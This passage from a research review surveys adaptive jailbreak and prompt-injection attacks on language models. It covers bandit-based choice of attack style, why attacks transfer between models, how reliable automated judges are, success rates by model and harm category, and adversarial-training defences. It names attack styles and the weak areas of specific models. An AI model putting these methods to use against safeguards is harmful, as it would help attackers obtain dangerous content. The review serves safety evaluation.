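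GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. The simulation closely mirrored the real system, so attacks found on it were more likely than usual to transfer, meaning to work on a different target.

All these results concern prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that take several messages. Since an injection can contain an explicit instruction, the results are little evidence of how well GPT-Red would find implicit requests.

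### Choosing among styles at test time

An attacker can also adapt without further training by learning which of its existing styles works best on the target. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler wants to win as often as possible on several machines with unknown odds. Trying an unfamiliar machine might reveal better odds, but it uses up a play on the best machine found so far.

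The cost of not knowing the best option in advance is called regret. If the best option succeeds at rate *μ*\* and the attacker makes *T* attempts with results *X*₁, …, *X*_T (1 for success, 0 for failure), the expected regret is

*R*(*T*) = *Tμ*\* − E[*X*₁ + … + *X*_T].

On model X, a guest who used style A for all 100 questions would expect 60 successes. A guest who used ten of those questions to test style B would expect 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.6 = 55 successes, a regret of five.

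In October 2025, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, applied this idea to ten attack styles, including slang, role-play and historical scenarios. They tested two standard rules for choosing among them. The ε-greedy rule normally picks the style with the best record so far, but occasionally picks one at random. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, gives each style a score that includes a bonus for having had few tries:

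score = success rate so far + *c*√(ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the total number of attempts, *n* is the number with that style and *c* controls the size of the bonus. Suppose *c* is 1, and a guest has succeeded with A six times out of ten and failed with B twice. A scores 0.6 + √(ln 12 / 10), or about 1.10, while B scores √(ln 12 / 2), or about 1.11. The guest would give B another try, because two failures are weak evidence.

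Ziakas and colleagues trained a separate small add-on to the same 7-billion-parameter model for each style. They rewarded the add-ons for prompts that the safety filter Llama Guard labelled unsafe, without querying any target. Training therefore took little compute, but the reward also favoured explicit wording, so a similar filter on the target's inputs would probably catch many of the prompts. The bandit rule doesn't depend on this reward and could also select among implicit styles.

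At test time, a smaller version of Llama Guard judged the target's replies, and the bandit used its verdicts to choose the next style. The table shows the style each rule chose most often and the share of attempts that used it.

| Target | UCB | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hypotheticals (17%) | Hypotheticals (76%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Historical scenarios (35%) | Uncommon dialects (71%) |
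| GPT-4o mini | Historical scenarios (23%) | Uncommon dialects (46%) |
| GPT-4o | Historical scenarios (24%) | Slang (46%) |

Ziakas and colleagues conclude that each model has its own pattern of weaknesses and that the bandit can help diagnose it. The evidence is mixed, because the two rules favour the same style only for Llama. An ε-greedy attacker can get stuck on a style that happened to work early, so its results may exaggerate the differences between models. UCB tests the styles more evenly, and it favoured the same style for all three OpenAI models. If UCB's results are more reliable, these models share a weakness that Llama lacks.

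Exploring lowers Red-Bandit's success rate when it has only one attempt per harmful request. The researchers compared it with Atoxia, an attacker that learns on one model and reuses its prompts on another. On GPT-4o, with one attempt per request, Atoxia succeeded on 48% of requests and Red-Bandit with UCB on 30%. With ten attempts, Atoxia reached 82% and Red-Bandit 93%. These figures count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and the targets all date from 2024 or earlier.

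The bandit helped only modestly once the attacker had been trained. In single attempts on Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the untrained attacker's success rate from 38.5% to 50.9%, but the trained attacker's only from 55.8% to 58.7%.

A bandit attacker can also use what it learns on one model against another. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), the attacker tries jailbreak methods on a substitute model, then attacks the real target with the ones that worked best. Choices learned on small models carried over well to larger ones in the same family, and sometimes to models from other companies. Only the relative strength of the methods has to transfer, not any finished prompt. Many published methods work on a wide range of models. Of the 30 that *Jailbreak Foundry* reproduced, 20 had success rates of at least 50% on six or more of ten models.

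### Why one attack can work on many models

Unlike Red-Bandit, UniAttack relies on attacks that are meant to work on any model and does not revise them for each target. Wang, Li and colleagues built it by combining elements of several published attacks. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (June 2026) reports that it succeeded on an average of 87% of the 520 AdvBench requests across nine models. The rate was 99% on Gemini 2.0 Flash but 36% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

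The average is somewhat inflated because one of the nine models was a version of Llama 3 without safety training, and the researchers had used Llama 3 and a DeepSeek model to develop the attack. But the attack also worked on Gemini, which they hadn't used, so it clearly transferred.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied why attacks transfer between models. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and the researchers used the average harmfulness of its answers as the measure of the prompt's strength on that model. They then checked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another.

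They also measured how similarly two models represent text, using only harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 prompts, they listed the 100 others that lay closest to it in a model's activations. If *G* and *G*′ are the sets of neighbouring prompts in two models, their similarity is

|*G* ∩ *G*′| / |*G* ∪ *G*′|,

the number of neighbour pairs that both models have, divided by the number that at least one has. If the models agreed on 50 of every 100 neighbours, the similarity would be 50/150, or one third.

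Among the most similar pairs of models, a prompt's strength on one model always predicted its success on the other well. Transfer varied among less similar pairs, but some still showed strong transfer. High similarity therefore seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

A correlation like this could have other causes, so the researchers also changed the similarity directly. They trained a Qwen model to imitate a Gemma model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve Qwen's safeguards, they mixed in its own refusals of harmful requests. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the models shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. Jailbreaks that were strong on Qwen then worked better on Gemma. The same happened with two other pairs of models.

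The imitating model never saw the other model's answers to harmful requests, so it can't have learned the weaknesses directly. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, not only gaps in their safety training. The imitating model may also have copied other habits that affect whether attacks transfer, such as how it follows instructions. Either way, the result suggests that models trained on similar data, or on each other's answers, will tend to share weaknesses.

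A shared developer is only a rough guide to this similarity. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared 82 models from 24 providers by the meaning of their replies to the same prompts. Models that gave similar replies tended to be about equally easy to jailbreak, even when the comparison used harmless prompts. A defence tuned on one model also transferred better to the models that behaved most like it than to others from the same provider. But two models with equal jailbreak rates may be vulnerable to different prompts, so these findings are weaker evidence about individual attacks than Angell and colleagues' results.

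### When transfer fails

Otherwise similar models can differ in how vulnerable they are to an attack because of their safeguards. When Wang and colleagues added a keyword filter, safety training and refusal rules to their Llama model that had no safety training, UniAttack's success rate fell from 98% to 60%, while the success rate of an attack based only on encoding fell from 93% to 1%. An attack that depends on one trick can fail almost every time when the target has a safeguard against that trick, while an attack that combines several is more likely to still work.

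Attacks also tended to transfer better from robust models to vulnerable ones than the other way around. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, worked on Opus, although they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models.

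Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses. A simpler explanation is that only strong attacks succeed against a hard target, and strong attacks usually work on easier targets too. The competition may also have inflated transfer, since participants could take an attack that worked on one model and adapt it for the next. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 scenarios across nine models.

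The reruns also provide a baseline for the experiment with nine targets, because they show how often attacks succeed again on their original target. Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, but at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. The attacks found on Opus therefore worked about as often on some other models as one would expect from a rerun on a robust model, so there is little sign that they were specialised to Opus.

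*ICON* (2026) took prompts that had jailbroken one model and reused them unchanged on several others. *JailBound* (2026) tuned its attacks on a small open model, and they had substantial success on other open models but much less on a Claude model.

| Study | Attacks found on | Tried on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ICON* | Claude 4.5 | GPT-4o | 96% |
| *ICON* | Claude 4.5 | Llama 4 | 92% |
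| *ICON* | GPT-4o | Qwen-max | 68% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Each other model | 44–81% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Qwen3 VL | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different goals and judges. *ICON* attributes the lower rate on Qwen-max to filtering specific to that model. *JailBound* lists filters, model size and differences in safety training as possible reasons for the low rate on Claude. Both explanations are plausible, but a success rate isn't enough to distinguish between them.

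Some kinds of attack also transfer better than others. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) studied implicit attacks in which ordinary-looking programming tasks never ask for a flaw but include extra requirements that lead a model to write insecure code. Tasks with requirements about what the program should do transferred from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5.2 in 61% of cases, and between most other pairs of models in 25% to 45%. Tasks with requirements about how to write the code transferred from DeepSeek-V3.2 in only 5% to 16% of cases. Models seem to interpret a program's purpose in similar ways but differ more in how they respond to constraints on style.

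The strictest test found the least transfer. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models and counted an attack as successful only if the AI agent completed a forbidden payment. Only 83 attacks succeeded against any model, 43 of those succeeded against exactly one, and none succeeded against more than five. The models were more alike in requesting forbidden payments than in completing them, so a looser definition of success would have shown more transfer.

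Even these results don't show complete specialisation. Of the 83 attacks, 40 beat two or more models. Only about three would have done so if the 140 successes had been scattered at random over all the attacks and models, so either some attacks were stronger in general or some models shared weaknesses.

The party example shows how shared and specialised weaknesses can arise together. Suppose X and Y learned from similar data, and styles A and B each worked 60% of the time on both. The developer of X then trained it to resist B, and the developer of Y trained it to resist A. This would produce the success rates in the opening table, where C is a weakness that neither developer had addressed. Styles A and B, which worked on both models before this training, would now each work on only one.

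Safety training separates models in this way only if developers train against different attacks. If they all use the same public collections, their models will learn to resist the same attacks and keep many of the same gaps. Training against a private attacker makes differences more likely. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resists many that still work on older GPT models. Finding its remaining weaknesses will probably require attacks aimed at it specifically, though it could still share a weakness that comes from how models in general represent text.

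## How often do adaptive attacks succeed against current models, and can the figures be trusted?

In *APort Vault*, an attack succeeded only if a payment went through, so nobody had to interpret the target's reply. Most jailbreak tests rely on a judge to do that, and two judges can produce very different success rates from the same replies.

The judge has to check that the reply is harmful and that it serves the attacker's original goal. The second check matters most for implicit attacks, because their wording differs from the goal. Suppose an automated guest keeps rewording its question until the party assistant explains how to hire a boathouse. The reply fully answers the reworded question, so a judge that compares only those two will record a success, even though the guest still doesn't know where the party is.

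A judge that relies on a reply's opening can make the opposite mistake and miss a harmful reply. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, read a random sample of replies that five judges had all marked harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or a cautious, educational tone, then supplied what the attacker wanted. The party assistant would do this if it wrote, "I can't share the venue, but please don't turn up at the boathouse before seven."

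### How JailMeter scores a reply

Huang and colleagues designed JailMeter to ignore everything in a reply that doesn't bear on the original question. It splits the work among several agents, all running on the same language model:

1. One agent divides the reply into units of meaning, such as a disclaimer or a single instruction.
2. A second picks out the units that answer the original question. These are the evidence.
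3. Two more score the evidence from 0 to 1, one for relevance to the question and one for conciseness, and explain their scores.
4. The second agent uses this feedback to revise its selection, and the cycle repeats until the quality stops rising or the system reaches a limit.
5. A final agent sees only the evidence and the original question, and decides whether the answer is complete.

The quality of the evidence is

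*s*_rel − *β*(1 − *s*_con),

where *s*_rel is the relevance score, *s*_con is the conciseness score and *β* sets the penalty for padding. Suppose the party assistant has hidden the venue in a long story, and *β* is 0.5. The whole story might score 0.9 for relevance and 0.2 for conciseness, for a quality of 0.5. The one sentence that names the boathouse might score 0.9 and 1, for a quality of 0.9, so JailMeter would keep that sentence and drop the rest.

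Huang and colleagues compared JailMeter with eight existing judges on their 330 labelled replies from GPT-4o mini, of which 73 were real successes. In the table, precision is the share of flagged replies that were real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge flagged. The last column, calculated from those two figures, gives the success rate a researcher using each judge would have reported, compared with the correct rate of 22%.

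| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Success rate it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailMeter | 97% | 93% | 95% | 22% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 80% | 53% | 85% | 35% |
| StrongREJECT's scoring rules | 81% | 69% | 26% | about 8% |
| Refusal keywords and Llama Guard | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JailbreakRadar's judge | 29% | 24% | 99% | 92% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a judge that never flagged anything would be right 78% of the time. The judge in the fourth row was no more accurate than that. JailbreakRadar's judge made the opposite error and counted almost any willing reply as a successful attack.

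Much of JailMeter's advantage comes from the question its final agent answers, since that agent reached 88% accuracy when it worked alone on the full reply. One round of picking out evidence raised accuracy to 91%, and the complete cycle raised it to 97%.

The comparison somewhat favours JailMeter, because Huang and colleagues labelled the replies by the standard they had built JailMeter to apply, which is whether a reply answers the request completely. Some of the other judges check for harmful content or broken rules instead. Requiring a complete answer also has a drawback for safety work, because half of a dangerous recipe counts as a failed attack even though it might help someone who already knows the other half.

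Huang and colleagues then used a smaller version of JailMeter to retest 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. Several methods did much worse than their inventors had reported. Newer models generally resisted better. Some small models also resisted well, because they couldn't follow the more complicated attacks.

### Why more attempts make a judge's errors worse

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, had a person check replies that StrongREJECT had scored as clearly harmful. In the worst case, an attack's success rate was 36.7% of goals by StrongREJECT's scores but only 11.7% by the human labels, so the automated figure was just over three times the human one.

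That number comes from one attack on one small model, a version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called Circuit Breakers, which often makes the model produce incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. It is based on 65 flagged replies. One of the researchers labelled them all without knowing which attack or defence had produced each one.

StrongREJECT missed most real successes in Huang and colleagues' test but counted too many here, probably partly because real successes were rare here. The attack made 128 attempts at each of what appear to be 60 goals, about 7,700 in total, and the judge flagged 65 replies, fewer than 1%. Wrongly flagging just one harmless reply in 200 would account for about 38 of those 65.

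When an attacker needs only one success per goal, each extra attempt raises the chance of a false success as well as a real one. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 72% after 128 attempts and 99% after 512. A target that never gave a harmful answer would then seem to fail on nearly every goal, and the attack with the most attempts would look strongest.

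Limbach and colleagues used the human labels to correct for this. Let *B* be the number of goals, *K*_z the number of flagged replies for goal *z*, and *p* the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. Their corrected success rate is

(1/*B*) Σ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*_z], summed over the goals.

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and the judge flags no replies for one goal, one reply for a second and five for a third. Counting every goal with a flagged reply as a success gives two out of three, or 67%. The correction counts the goals as 0, 0.3 and 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, for an average of 38%. This is still too high if the judge keeps making the same mistake about one goal, because the correction treats the judge's errors as independent. The correction also ignores harmful replies that the judge never flagged.

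StrongREJECT gives each reply a score from 0 to 1, so researchers must choose a cut-off for counting an attack as successful. On the Circuit Breakers model, an attack that sends hundreds of random variations of a request succeeded on 55% of goals with a cut-off of 0.5, but only 5% with a cut-off of 0.8. The same change lowered the success rate of IHO, the researchers' own trained attacker, from 100% to 62%. The results at the higher cut-off suggest that the random attack seldom got anything seriously harmful, despite its 55% success rate at the lower one.

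IHO was also tested with the stricter cut-off on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model whose provider adds a content filter. In up to 128 attempts per goal, IHO succeeded on 85% of goals, and a version trained only on an older Qwen model succeeded on 92.5%. Two earlier attack methods succeeded on 22.5% and 27.5%. IHO's success rate remained high after the human correction.

Limbach and colleagues first considered OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though the team had research access for red teaming. They avoided Anthropic's models for similar reasons. The suspension suggests that account monitoring can stop an attacker who makes thousands of attempts. Published success rates may therefore over-represent models whose providers don't intervene.

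### Four kinds of attack on three Anthropic models

Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An open-weight model without safety training wrote the attacks. Their 7,826 harmful goals ranged from insults and copyright infringement to malware and the exploitation of children.

Two of the four attack families, TAP and PAIR, use the target's replies to choose or revise prompts. The third rewrites each request once using a persuasion strategy, such as an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback. The fourth disguises requests in six fixed ways, including encodings and stock role-play.

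A fast scorer first picked out apparent successes, and five judge models from five other companies then reviewed them. Franco counted a success only if at least four judges agreed. For PAIR on Opus 4.8, the scorer flagged about half of the attempts, but the panel confirmed only 7.7%.

The table gives confirmed successes as a share of attempts.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
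| Tree search (TAP) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Iterative refinement (PAIR), incomplete | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

An "attempt" means something different in each row. A tree-search attempt is a whole search for one goal, using many prompts, while a persuasion attempt is a single rewriting. The fixed disguises had six attempts per goal, so the share of goals achieved could be up to six times the rate shown, which is still very low at about 1% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

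The PAIR row covers only 38 of the 55 kinds of harm on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5. Franco calls the Fable 5 rate a lower bound, but including the missing kinds of harm could have raised or lowered it. Only the number of successes is certain to be a lower bound.

An attacker who tries more than one method can achieve more goals than any single row shows. On Fable 5.1, tree search and persuasion succeeded 1,282 times in total. Together they achieved between 9% of the 7,826 goals, if persuasion only repeated tree search's successes, and 16%, if they always succeeded on different goals. The corresponding range is 9% to 12% for Opus 4.8 and about 5% for Fable 5.

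Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. That is true if the attacker would accept any of thousands of harmful answers, but tree search failed more than nine times out of ten when the attacker had one particular goal. The searches were short, so they can't show how often longer ones would succeed.

#### Implicit attacks and adaptive attacks give different results

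Franco attributes most of the remaining risk to adaptive attacks, but persuasion, which doesn't adapt, did nearly as well as tree search on Fable 5.1. The fixed disguises, which many researchers would call implicit attacks, don't adapt either, and they almost never worked on the two models that faced them. The most heavily concealed wording therefore did worst in this study. A current model can decode a disguised request and recognise it, but may find it harder to recognise a harmful request that comes with a plausible reason.

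None of the rows measures only implicit attacks in the narrower sense, where the text never states the harmful goal. Tree search can produce prompts with or without a stated goal. Some persuasive prompts probably state it openly and add a pretext, but Franco doesn't report how many.

Even tree search often succeeded without adapting. Just over half of its successes on both Fable models came in the first step, when it writes prompts before seeing any reply from the target. This share is approximate because Franco's counts by step don't quite match the confirmed totals. On Fable 5, first-step successes came to about 3% of goals, compared with 0.4% for persuasion, although neither had any feedback. Much of tree search's advantage therefore seems to come from making several varied tries at each goal, as in Bayoumi and colleagues' experiment with hidden replies.

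#### How strict should the panel be?

Of the five judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20% of the reviewed replies harmful, while the other four labeled between 58% and 67% harmful. A reply that met the four-of-five rule was therefore usually one that every judge except Gemini labeled harmful. Franco recalculated the combined rate for tree search and persuasion under stricter and looser rules.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
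|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 did best under every rule. Fable 5.1 did worst when at least three judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 did worst under looser rules. Judges disagreed about whether many of Opus 4.8's replies were harmful, so the ranking of Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 depends on how one treats borderline cases.

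The panel reviews only the attempts that the fast scorer flagged as successes, so it can remove false successes but can't recover real ones that the scorer missed. In Fable 5.1's tree search, the attacker model did its own scoring, and the panel confirmed 94% of the successes it flagged, compared with 54% to 60% for the other two models. A scorer that is right so often may be missing borderline successes, which would make Fable 5.1's rate too low by comparison.

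### When the model returns nothing

Many attempts got no reply, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Suppose one party assistant replies to 90 of 100 veiled questions and reveals the venue in 9 of those replies, while another replies to only 50 of 100 and reveals it in 5. The second looks almost twice as safe when all 100 questions are counted (5% against 9%), but both reveal the venue in 10% of their replies.

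Franco's results for tree search follow this pattern. The table leaves out empty replies but includes written refusals.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that drew a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, successes among replies | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, successes among replies | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Tree search succeeded less often overall against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, mainly because Fable 5 did not always reply. When it did reply, the attack worked about as often as on Opus 4.8. The models still differ clearly under persuasion attacks, which succeeded nearly 14 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

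Each column covers only the prompts that one model answered, so the calculation doesn't establish Franco's reading of this as a difference "among prompts they all answered". If Fable 5 returned nothing to the most dangerous prompts, the remaining ones were easier to handle safely. A fairer comparison would use only the goals on which all three models replied, though the prompts could still differ.

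An empty reply protects the public as well as a refusal does, so the overall success rate is the better measure of how much harmful material an attacker gets. The success rate among non-empty replies is more useful to a developer who wants to make the model less evasive and needs to know what might happen when it replies more often.

### Each model has different weak points

The overall rates hide large differences between subjects. The next table combines tree search and persuasion in five of Franco's ten categories.

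| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Crime and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Ethical and social harm | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |

Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests. Attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time for phishing and ransomware and 21.9% for developing exploits, while the rates for both Fable models were at or near zero on these subjects. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation (45.6%), white-collar crime (31.7%) and violence or gore (27.6%). Fable 5 had few bad results, but attacks seeking misinformation succeeded against it 21.7% of the time, more often than against either of the other two models.

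The low cybersecurity rates fit what Anthropic says about Fable's extra classifiers in that area, though Franco didn't test whether the classifiers were responsible. The subjects where Fable 5.1 did badly have more innocent uses, such as writing a violent scene for a novel or learning how a scheme works in order to investigate fraud.

Anthropic may also allow the model to give some of those answers. The judges decided whether a reply was harmful, not whether it broke Anthropic's rules, so a permissive policy on violent fiction could show up in the results as a weakness in the model.

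### Why did the newest model do worst?

The success rate across tree search and persuasion attacks fell from 5.8% on Opus 4.8 to 2.7% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.2% on Fable 5.1. Persuasion accounts for about two-thirds of the extra successes on Fable 5.1 compared with Fable 5. Part of the rest comes from Fable 5.1 being more likely to reply.

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two and used a newer Qwen model to write the attacks, so any difference in results between the Fable models may partly reflect the change of attacker.

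Franco gives two reasons why a better attacker can't explain everything. The stronger one is that tree search succeeded on 10.2% of child-safety goals on Fable 5 but only 5.5% on Fable 5.1, and a better attacker shouldn't lower the success rate. The models themselves must differ in at least that area, unless the change of scorer hid some successes. The other reason, that a better attacker should have raised the success rates of all the attacks by similar amounts, is weak. Persuasion depends on a single draft, so it may benefit more from a better writer than tree search does, which can discard its bad drafts.

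Repeating the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker would show how much of the rise is due to the model rather than the attacker. Until then, it is reasonable to think that Fable 5.1 is more susceptible to persuasion, but the size of the gap is not reliable. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is more reliable because both were tested with the same attacker in the same round.

Fable 5.1's result is also a poor predictor of Fable 5.2's, because the success rates didn't fall steadily from one release to the next. Franco used the models through an API, without the system prompts, output filters and monitoring that a finished product may add.

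### Models that one fixed attack still breaks

Fixed disguises failed on Anthropic's models, but FAR.AI found that a single fixed technique defeated the safeguards of two leading Chinese open-weight models in 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every openly harmful request, but that attacks reached success rates of 98% to 100% in every area tested. One of the three attacks was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, reused unchanged. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of openly harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers used one fixed technique.

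A lenient judge could exaggerate such figures. But the jailbroken DeepSeek model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, so the attack hadn't made it compliant but useless. The weakness is also permanent in copies people have already downloaded, since the developer can't patch them.

These models refuse open requests about as well as any others, so a test with only open requests would have rated them among the safest. Their results also show why an attacker's ability to adapt isn't always worth measuring first. If a fixed attack works 99% of the time, adapting it can raise the success rate by at most one percentage point.

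FAR.AI's leaderboard covers closed models in a similar way. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that experts assembled. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They also estimated the cost to an attacker of finding one universal jailbreak by random search.

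| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The experts didn't adapt their attacks to any one model. They mostly left out techniques that contribute little, and their attacks worked best in the same areas as random ones. For the two weak models, choosing techniques by knowing which are good therefore worked much better than choosing at random, even without any feedback from the target.

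The zeros for Fable 5 are compatible with Franco's 5% for tree search, because a model can fail occasionally on many subjects without having a single weakness that attackers can exploit across a whole area. Franco's attacker wrote a new prompt for every goal and needed to succeed only once, while a universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most goals. FAR.AI also tested only the most dangerous subjects, where Anthropic concentrates its safeguards.

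Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks does not rule out rare successful ones. If 0.3% of the possible combinations of techniques were universal attacks, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues estimate that their techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000 universal attacks.

An update can also fix one area and leave others exposed, as Franco found with Anthropic's models. Ten of the experts' attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

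Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that search against a live target, so their test gives no direct evidence about adaptive attackers. Expert testers who can adapt have had more success in the past. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5, Davies said his team had jailbroken every frontier model it examined during two years of work with most of the leading developers, although better safeguards had made the work much harder. Newer models have since replaced those, but a similar team could still find universal jailbreaks in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that a fixed set of attacks would miss.

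## What makes these attacks fail more often, and at what cost?

Attacks fail more often when developers train a model on attacks that have worked, check its answers before users see them, or consider what else a user has been asking. These defenses cause refusals, delays or lost privacy for legitimate users, and they use more of the developers' computing power.

### Training the model on known attacks

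If guests keep using the taxi question to get the venue out of the party assistant, the host could train the assistant to refuse that question. Nasr and colleagues tested three published defences that train a model on attacks, and adaptive attackers beat all three. MetaSecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96% of the attacks found by an adaptive search. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, stopped none of the adaptive attacks on HarmBench.

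Researchers in image recognition had run into the same problem years earlier. Training on a fixed set of attacks *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ means choosing the model's weights *θ* to minimise the average loss

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*θ*, *a*ᵢ).

Image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when researchers searched for new attacks on the current weights throughout training, and minimised the loss on the worst one:

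min over *θ* of [max over *a* in *A* of *L*(*θ*, *a*)].

Here *A* is the set of attacks the search can reach, and the model becomes robust only to those attacks. If the search covers only taxi and parking questions, the party assistant may still reveal the venue in a poem.

OpenAI's GPT-Red, which trains against several models while they learn to resist it, approximates this kind of search. In smaller controlled runs, Wallace and colleagues compared it with attackers that didn't learn. Targets that trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. GPT-5.6 itself trained on a set of attacks that GPT-Red had generated, so its training falls between the two formulas.

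#### Testing GPT-5.6 on attacks it hadn't seen

A model can learn to resist the attacks it was trained on but remain vulnerable to others, as Yun and colleagues' small models did. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-5.6 on the half of GPT-Red's attacks that succeeded least often and tested it on the other half. They also left out of training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding.

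| What GPT-5.6 faced | What was new to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, unseen datasets and agentic coding | The attacks, the tasks or the whole area | Resisted over 50% of attacks in every set, and 89% in the best |
| GPT-Red attacking live in a replica of the public competition | The scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for that competition | The attacks and their authors | None succeeded |

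Splitting the attacks by strength makes the test harder than a random split would, because the model trains on the weaker attacks and is then tested on the stronger ones.

The first two results measure different things, so both can be true. The researchers chose the strong attacks because they had already worked, while the 4% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including its bad ones. Neither figure estimates how often a real attacker would succeed. Real products also have safeguards that these tests left out.

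The design's main weakness is that GPT-Red wrote the training attacks and most of the test attacks, so the weaker and stronger halves probably share many tricks. For example, GPT-Red often planted text that imitates the target's own reasoning. When such attacks were given directly in the chat, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, but GPT-5.6's training had probably included this trick many times. People wrote the competition attacks, but those are a fixed set designed to beat older models.

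All these tests also concern prompt injection, so a model could pass every test in the table and still answer a veiled harmful question.

OpenAI's tests of the next model, GPT-6 Astra, fill some of these gaps. Half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had produced no training data. The multi-message tests also used attackers that Astra had not been trained against and that were, according to OpenAI, quite different from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on both sets of tests.

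Gray Swan, which builds red-teaming tools, tested Astra on 1,810 indirect prompt injections from its own public contests. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's GPT-Red tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of injections. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed only 3.1% of the time. Gray Swan had picked its attacks from successful contests, which could explain the difference, but a developer's own attacker may also make a model look more resistant than an outsider's would.

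#### What training costs

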